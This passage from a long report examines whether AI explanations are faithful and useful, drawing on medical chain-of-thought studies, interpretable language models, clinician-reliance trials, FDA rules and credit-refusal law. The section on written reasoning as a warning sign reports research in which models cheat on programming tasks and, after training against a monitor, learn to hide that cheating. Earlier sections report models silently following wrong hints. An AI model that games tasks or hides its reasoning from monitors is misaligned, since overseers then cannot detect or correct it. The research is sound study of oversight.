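Claude was more open, but it was no better at resisting the hint. A subtler cue had almost no effect on any of the three models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them example questions whose answer was always B, and on questions where B was wrong, the models chose it no more than 2% of the time. Older models had been much easier to mislead this way.

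Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have warned that hint tests can overstate the problem. A model might work through the evidence, reach an answer and use the hint only to settle a remaining doubt. If it then leaves out the hint, its stated reasoning is incomplete, but every step may still be true, and a user who typed the hint already knows it is there.

The omission matters more when the reader wants an independent opinion. Suppose a referral letter says "probable migraine", and a model adopts that diagnosis but writes a rationale based only on the symptoms. A doctor would take this as a second opinion, although the model has largely repeated the diagnosis in the letter.

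Many developers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as an account of the model's workings. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify excerpts from them. They found that 21.7% of the papers relied on the written reasoning being faithful, for example by reading it to diagnose a model's errors or to argue that a system was safe. The figure was 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't build their methods on it.

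Barez and colleagues ask that written reasoning include every factor that mattered and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer. They draw on Fleisher's idea that a simplified explanation can still give real understanding, so they don't ask for a record of every internal step. This is a fair standard for a refusal or a diagnosis, because a missing factor may be the one a person needed to challenge.

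### Removing what the model cites

Hints are artificial, so other researchers test whether the facts a model cites as reasons affect its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to two medical models (MedGemma and OpenBioLLM) and four general ones (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1). Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts it said it had relied on, usually five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

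The other 76.7% of the reasons weren't necessarily invented, because a reason can contribute to a decision even if removing it alone doesn't change the outcome. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four signs: fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a cloudy X-ray. A patient has all four, and the model cites them all. Deleting any one leaves three, so the diagnosis stays the same and the explanation scores zero out of four. But the model relied only on these signs, and deleting any three would change its answer. The Shapley formula would give each sign a quarter of the credit. Similarly, the missed payment counted against the toy lender's first applicant, even though removing it didn't reverse the refusal.

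This may also explain why deleting a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones, and why it had more effect on hard questions than on easy ones. A question is often easy because several signs point to the same diagnosis, so no single sign is essential. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models use shortcuts on easy questions and make up the reasons afterwards.

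The test can also be wrong in the other direction. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, at a setting that allows some randomness, the models gave the same answer only about 88% of the time. If the deletion test used a similar setting, some of the changed answers were due to chance. Chance would also affect wrong answers most, since models' answers vary more when their confidence is low. In the study's worked example, the deleted concepts included DiGeorge syndrome. This was the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case summary, so it isn't clear what the researchers deleted.

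Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their three models. For each step of the reasoning, they blanked out the passage it quoted from the question, and about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They call this a lower bound, because deleting one step at a time misses the joint effect of several steps. A better test would delete the cited facts in every combination. With five facts, that takes 31 queries per question instead of 5, which is feasible for an audit. It would also help to record how far each deletion lowers the probability the model gives to its answer, because this probability can fall a long way before the answer changes.

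In a result that doesn't depend on deletion, Bolla and colleagues found that two models agreed on the answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording. Still, a hospital that uses a second model to confirm the first one's answer should check whether they agree for the same reasons.

### Changing the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the facts instead of deleting them. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its reasoning and answered acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer, with reasoning that still discussed acute mountain sickness.

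Researchers tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, changing details such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of a symptom, or whether the patient had a fever. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to 72.9% of these edits. The rate ranged from 26% to 96%. They had no such measurements for the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

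Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. The complaint is that the reasoning didn't reflect the new fact. This covers both omissions, which may be fine if the omitted fact, such as a patient's new age, doesn't affect the answer, and false statements, such as saying "acute" when the question says "chronic".

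Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second test. They deleted steps from the model's reasoning, swapped key words or cut the text in half, then had the model continue to an answer. For the typical model, accuracy didn't change. Nine of the open models also did about as well, at the median, when they answered without writing any reasoning. The models apparently didn't need the text they wrote to answer these questions.

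The researchers call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't produce the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful. If a model recognises a disease from similar cases and then writes out the textbook argument for it, a doctor can check the argument against the patient. In the terms used earlier, the doctor has a justification but no account of the cause. The doctor can use the justification to judge whether the diagnosis is defensible, but can't use it to predict when the model will fail.

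### Written reasoning as a warning sign

Defenders of chain of thought argue that it is most reliable when a model needs it to solve the task. A model can answer an exam question in one step, but for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them, which makes the text part of the computation. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, models struggle to evade a monitor that reads it. Bowen Baker and colleagues showed the same year that such monitoring can catch models cheating on programming tasks.

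Reading a model's stated reasoning is a good way to find problems, even if that reasoning is too often incomplete to explain individual decisions. If a model writes down a plan to cheat in 40% of the cases where it cheats, someone reading the text will catch many of them. But finding no problems in the text is weak evidence that a decision was sound. A refused applicant also needs the reasons in their own case, and a 40% chance that the stated reasons are complete is of little use to them.

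Training can also make a model's stated reasoning useless for detecting cheating. Baker and colleagues found that a model rewarded for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning.

A lender could cause the same problem by accident if it found that its model's reasoning sometimes mentioned an applicant's district and trained the model until the mentions stopped. The model might have stopped using the district or only stopped mentioning it, and the lender would have lost the easiest way to find out. It should instead rerun applications with the district changed and see whether the decisions change.

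### Language models built to be interpretable

Some developers are trying to train models whose internal computation is easier to read. In one approach, described by Barez and colleagues, they train a model with most of its internal connections set to zero, so that researchers can more easily find the small circuit behind a behaviour. But such a model would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is impractical for now.

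The company Guide Labs has gone further in scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They labelled over a trillion words and word fragments of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, such as politics or a formal tone. Just before the model chooses each piece of output, it has to express its internal state as a sum:

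internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts are ones the model learns on its own, and the residual is whatever remains. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible next word splits exactly into the same three parts. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. In tests of smaller versions, the loss in performance stayed roughly constant as model size increased.

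An exact split can still leave the decision unexplained. Suppose a lender used such a model, and the next word would be either "refused" or "approved":

| Source of the score | "Refused" | "Approved" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: late payment | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Named concept: banking | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

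Among the named concepts, "banking" contributes most to the score for "refused", but it adds just as much to the score for "approved", so it doesn't affect the choice. "Late payment" does count towards refusal, but two-thirds of the difference between the two scores comes from concepts that nobody has named. Guide Labs measures, among other things, the share of a score that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, which would be high here, at 92%.

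A concept can hold information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also holds information about gender. In a lending model, "part-time work" might do the same. The split into concepts also begins late in the model's computation. The concept module holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the rest of the network, which computes how strongly each concept applies, is as hard to interpret as any other. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, so it isn't interpretable in the way a points score is.

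The design has advantages over after-the-fact methods. The concepts are part of the calculation, so a developer can suppress one and see what the model writes without it. The model learned during training to handle missing words, so a blank input is a sensible baseline for measuring how much each word mattered. A network that has never seen blank inputs may react to them unpredictably. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, although the resemblance doesn't prove that those texts caused the output.

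### Relying on these methods for one decision

None of these methods is ready to support a decision about a particular patient or applicant. An attribution graph explains one piece of output, but a reasoned decision may run to hundreds of words. Even with the tools already built, an expert typically needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

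Repeating the analysis might not give the same result, either. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding features, produced a different set of features when retrained from a different random start. Two experts who separately trained their own tools on the same model could then describe the same refusal in different terms.

The worst problem is that researchers using this method could miss the process they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues write that the chance of this is significant, so finding no dangerous process would be only slight evidence that the model was safe. The same applies to a search for discrimination. A graph that showed an applicant's ethnicity driving a refusal, and passed the test on the original model, would be powerful evidence for the applicant, but a lender would have a poor defence if it relied on a graph that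 didn't show this.

Until that changes, an institution can use a language model to help with such decisions without letting it make them. A lender could have the model read bank statements and fill in the years of credit history, the missed payments and the credit use. The lender would then apply the points rule to those three facts. The model might still misread a statement, but the applicant could check the facts against the documents, and nobody would have to trust the model's account of how it found them.

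## Healthcare: do explanations help clinicians decide?

When an AI system advises a doctor, the patient does best if the doctor follows the advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, as opposed to overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). Many people who want explanations or readable models in medicine expect them to improve reliance, since a doctor who can see the reasons should be better at telling good advice from bad. In experiments, this has happened less often than they expected.

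### Accuracy and reliance

The accuracy of a doctor who works with AI is

accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, k is the share of right advice that the doctor keeps, and c is the share of wrong advice that the doctor replaces with the right answer. Suppose one doctor is selective and another is trusting:

| | AI right about 80 of 100 patients | AI right about 50 of 100 patients |
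|---|---|---|
| Selective doctor (keeps 90% of right advice, corrects 50% of wrong advice) | 72 + 10 = 82 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| Trusting doctor (keeps all right advice, corrects 20% of wrong advice) | 80 + 4 = 84 | 50 + 10 = 60 |

The trusting doctor does slightly better with the good system and much worse with the poor one. An explanation that only made doctors more trusting would look helpful in a trial of a good system but harm patients at a hospital where the system worked badly. So researchers have to measure doctors' responses to right and wrong advice separately.

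### Biased advice about breathing failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

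The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw saliency maps of the X-rays, in the form of heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed as follows:

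| Source of the advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy from biased AI advice by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped by more than 2 points. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

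These heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area covered bone, remember that bones thin with age, and infer that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia.

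Other studies of image explanations have had similarly weak results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last increase was not significant. In 2024 Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested 116 dermatologists on images of possible melanomas. Explanations made the dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the AI, but did not make them significantly more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

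Surveys can easily miss this difference. In one survey described in the same review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but those ratings don't show that anyone made a better decision. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### A readable formula and an unusual apartment

Readable models have had mixed results too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people saw details of apartments in New York, and most also saw a model's predictions. The model had either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some people could read its formula. Every group that saw a model got the same predictions, so any difference in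 behaviour between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who could read the two-input formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, even though most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and those who could read the formula made the worst. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had much the same results.

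Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

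The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, a doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has given the prediction a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. People gave about the same weight to the two-input formula as to the eight-input black box.

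The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so the results may not carry over to doctors. The results also don't weaken the best argument for readable models, which is that experts can find faults in them before they are used on patients. Researchers found the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia study this way. A developer with time to study the apartment formula could likewise check what price it gives when bathrooms outnumber bedrooms. The experiments do suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on busy staff to find such faults one patient at a time. It would probably do better to have experts read the model in advance and have the software flag unusual patients.

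### Language models that give reasons

Language models can explain their advice in words, which doctors may find easier to use than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three had advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in different formats:

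| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

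Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the bare diagnosis.

GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for much of the 7.2-point gap between those two groups. In cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, not a significant difference. That comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, so it could miss a real benefit. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether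 the advice was right. The reasoning may well help, but the trial doesn't establish that it makes radiologists better at catching errors.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital couldn't have picked the best one by asking them.

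GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. This pattern is common. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the combination performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference to its performance.

### Why the results differ

Expertise is part of the reason. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment treat hospital patients in general, and a radiologist might have seen more quickly that the heatmap had picked out bone. But expertise doesn't guarantee better use of AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), qualified radiographers were more accurate than students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Some of the radiographers may have qualified too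 recently to differ much from final-year students. Experts can also benefit from explanations. In Spitzer's trial, subspecialists diagnosing cases in their own field were about 13 points more accurate with the AI's step-by-step reasoning than without AI.

Explanations also take time to read. In that trial, the reasoning averaged 189 words, against 63 for the bare diagnosis, and the radiologists had no time limit. A doctor with patients waiting might read only the last line and get little more than a bare diagnosis.

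Whether an explanation helps probably depends most on whether the doctor can check it against the patient. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI unless they make its answer easier to verify. Suppose a system diagnoses a lung abscess because the scan shows a cavity containing fluid. A radiologist can look for the cavity and, if it isn't there, has reason to doubt the diagnosis. A heatmap over the same spot gives the radiologist no claim to check.

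If this is right, a language model's written reasons can help a doctor even when they are unfaithful. Jabbour's heatmaps correctly showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, but most clinicians couldn't use them. A hospital that wants help with individual decisions should look for reasons that doctors can check, while a developer trying to find out what a model has learned needs faithful explanations.

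### The US independent-review rule

US law gives software makers a strong incentive to provide reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
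2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's latest guidance on these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. It isn't binding, but it describes when the agency expects to regulate companies' software. Jabbour's and Spitzer's systems both analysed scans or X-rays, so similar commercial products would count as devices however good their explanations were. Software that advises patients directly would also count as a device.

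To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. They should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and identify any missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information.

The FDA's new guidance is looser than the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics said the earlier version added conditions that weren't in the law. According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), developers can now summarize their general approach and put the most relevant information first. The FDA also won't enforce its device rules against some software that gives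 a single recommendation or risk score, where only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, it wouldn't enforce them against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would still regulate one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of this but worry that risk scores could harm patients if they haven't been properly validated.

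### What would satisfy the rule

A readable model has an advantage because a doctor can see how each fact about the patient affected the result, but a points table alone wouldn't be enough. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests what to do after a mammogram, and its developer says only that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software fails the FDA's test partly because doctors can't tell which variables most influenced a recommendation, which a points table would show them. It also fails because they can't tell whether the cases resemble their own patients, for instance in ethnicity or breast density, and a points table wouldn't solve that problem unless its developer also described the data behind it.

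The rule does not exclude black boxes either. The FDA asks for background information "regardless of the complexity of the software" and whether or not it is proprietary, and lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. A feature attribution could supply the missing list of influential variables if it was accurate.

In deciding which software to regulate, the FDA may give more weight to sources than to a description of the model. It would exempt software that matches a patient with kidney failure to the criteria in treatment guidelines and shows the doctor how they match. It would regulate a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies if the tool doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best fit the patient. The FDA is mostly asking for a justification, in the sense used earlier.

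A language model's stated reasons could therefore help if they cited real guidelines and applied them correctly to the patient. They would be much weaker evidence of which facts influenced the recommendation, because the models Afolabi and colleagues tested followed most wrong hints, often without mentioning them.

Adding sources doesn't fully solve this. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model looks up medical texts to explain a black box's predictions about diabetes. Doctors would see the explanation only when the language model made the same prediction as the black box, which happened for 82% of patients in the test. The two models can agree for different reasons, so the texts might support the diagnosis without describing how the black box reached it. Doctors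 probably also need to know when the models disagree.

The fourth condition is weak because it concerns what doctors are able to review, and the experiments show that people can miss errors they are able to review. The people who saw the apartment formula had everything they needed to catch the error, but did worse than those who didn't see the formula. The FDA recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated advice and warns developers against information overload, but says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing". It should expect every developer who claims the exemption to show that doctors catch planted errors.

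Software that doctors can't review for themselves is regulated as a device, and the FDA can require evidence of its safety and performance before anyone sells it. The law offers a compromise between people who want reasons and people who want testing, since a developer can either make the software reviewable or submit it to the regulator. The compromise works only if doctors actually review the software that is exempt.

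The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including language models. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper for comment, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds of responses. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Doctors may be able to check one recommendation even if they can't evaluate a whole system. But if they often can't check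 the recommendation either, it makes little sense to exempt software on the assumption that they will.

### What the patient is owed

Before treatment, a doctor normally has to tell the patient what it involves, its expected benefits and risks, and the alternatives. The doctor can do this without explaining how an AI model calculated its recommendation. Patients can give informed consent to take lithium although nobody fully understands how it works, and they can also give informed consent to an operation that a black-box model recommended.

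Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that US law on informed consent generally doesn't require doctors to tell patients that AI contributed to a recommendation. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a more demanding standard the same year. They think patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and so need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the doctor. Their standard seems about right for serious decisions. If a biased model labels an 82-year-old as a likely pneumonia case, the patient would learn more from hearing that the system is unreliable for people over 80 than from seeing a heatmap.

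The patient may also need to know what the system is designed to achieve. Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that a system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive builds in a preference that some patients don't share. A patient who would accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects can't correct for this unless the doctor mentions it.

Doctors should also be honest about their own reasons. A doctor who has checked the scan and agrees with the software can explain what the scan shows, but one who is relying on the software's track record should tell the patient so and say how often it is wrong about similar people. Reading out a language model's rationale would be misleading if the doctor presented it as their own judgment, or as a known account of how the model decided. Disclosure matters most when the recommendation rests mainly on the AI, and few patients would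 want to hear about every automatic check for drug interactions.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

A good trial would give every group of doctors the same AI advice, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, so that differences between groups couldn't come from better advice. One group would see only the advice, another would also see the explanation, and a third would see a fake explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes how to make fakes. The researchers shuffled how much an explanation said each fact about the patient had contributed, had experts confirm that the results weren't plausible by chance, and showed them to clinicians without warning. If doctors do just as well with fakes, the information in the real explanation isn't helping them. If an interpretable model makes the same predictions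 as the AI, a fourth group could use that model.

Some of the advice would have to be wrong, with some errors that are easy to check and some that aren't. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so this part of the trial should use past cases whose diagnosis is known. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (2026) recommends measuring whether clinicians detect failures, how much they rely on the system, when they override it and how their decisions change. Researchers should also record how long each decision takes, and run part of the trial under the time pressure of a normal clinic.

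The trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors overrule 70% of wrong advice without an explanation and 80% with one. Researchers would need about 290 judgments of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each doctor judges several cases. Spitzer's trial had 120 such judgments in the group shown only the diagnosis and 92 in the group shown step-by-step reasoning.

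The explanations would succeed if doctors overruled more wrong advice with them than with the advice alone or with fake explanations, without rejecting more right advice. Researchers could then randomly assign some clinics to use the explanations with real patients and see whether those patients do better. If doctors did no better with the explanations than with the advice alone, hospitals would have little reason to pay for explanations as a safeguard, and the FDA would have little reason to exempt software because it provides them.

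## Credit: what a refused applicant must be told

Legislators and courts have set more detailed rules for explaining credit refusals than for explaining most other decisions. US lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal. In the European Union, people can demand an account of how their data produced the result. Germany's largest credit bureau has now published its whole points table, so it is possible to see how much a fully interpretable score helps the people it rates.

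### Specific reasons in the United States

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender breaks the rule if the only reason it gives is that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

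Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted, so a letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

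These rules require lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, but very little justification for them. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of the age of their car must tell them so, but doesn't have to show them that old cars predict default.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. The lender must name the bureau that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it. The lender must also disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant whose file lists a missed payment that never happened will probably find the copy more useful than the lender's reasons for refusal, because the copy shows the wrong entry and the bureau must investigate if the applicant disputes it.

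### Turning a score into reasons

Lenders usually choose their reasons from a list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the reasons.

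The choice can change the letter. The toy lender's first applicant had 6 years of history, one missed payment and 45% credit use. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of history | +18 | +21 | 3 | +36 | 18 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | 9 | −9 | 6 |
| Credit use | −15 | −5 | 10 | −12 | 3 |

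A lender that gives two reasons would cite credit use and the missed payment under the first method, and length of history and the missed payment under the second. Both letters comply with the commentary, and the lender doesn't have to state in either one which comparison it made. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the reference. The first method seems more useful to applicants, because it compares them with people who only just got the loan.

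### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

A points score gives each factor its own points, so the lender can read off the shortfalls. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no such points. Lenders that use one can produce reasons with an attribution method instead:

1. The lender calculates a Shapley value for each input, using a reference group such as recently approved applicants.
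2. It adds together the values of related inputs, such as several measures of credit use.
3. It ranks the groups that raised the estimated risk.
4. It translates the top groups into reason codes.

The ranking depends on how the factors are grouped as well as on the reference. Suppose a missed payment has a share of 10 points and four measures of credit use have 4 points each. The missed payment ranks first if each factor is counted separately, but credit use ranks first, with 16 points, if its four measures are counted together.

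In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It warned in a footnote that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular in September 2023, the bureau added that lenders can't just tick the closest phrase on its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

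The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act still requires specific reasons, so a lender with a complex model has the same duty as before. But the agency's statement of how that duty applies to explanation methods is gone, which leaves more for courts to decide. Applicants are badly placed to bring the question to court because they can't easily tell from a letter whether the reasons it gives are the right ones.

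As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, required more. Businesses had to tell people refused credit how much and in what way an AI system had contributed to the decision, what kinds of data it had used and where the data came from. People could also correct the data and appeal. State legislators postponed the law in 2025 and took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189, so lenders can't rely on the original text.

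### The credit bureau as decision maker

In the EU, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but the person keeps safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

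These rules used to leave a gap for credit bureaus. A bank that refused a loan often didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. The bureau knew, but could argue that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany. According to Taylor Wessing's (2023) summary, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bureau's customers rely significantly on the score. The bureau then needs one of the exceptions and must give the person an explanation.

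The ruling left the meaning of "significantly" open to argument. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly relies significantly on that score. The answer is less clear when the bank also considers income and spending, and the German consumer federation vzbv has pointed out that there is no general definition of when a score is decisive.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's next case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The court enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

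According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

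The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a merely plausible account wouldn't be enough. The ruling doesn't settle how accurate an after-the-fact approximation must be. A company that uses one should expect a court to ask how it knows the approximation is accurate.

The suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but a credit bureau can follow it only in part. Dun & Bradstreet could calculate how the customer's rating would change if her data were different, but it would have to know the phone company's cut-off to say whether she would have got the contract.

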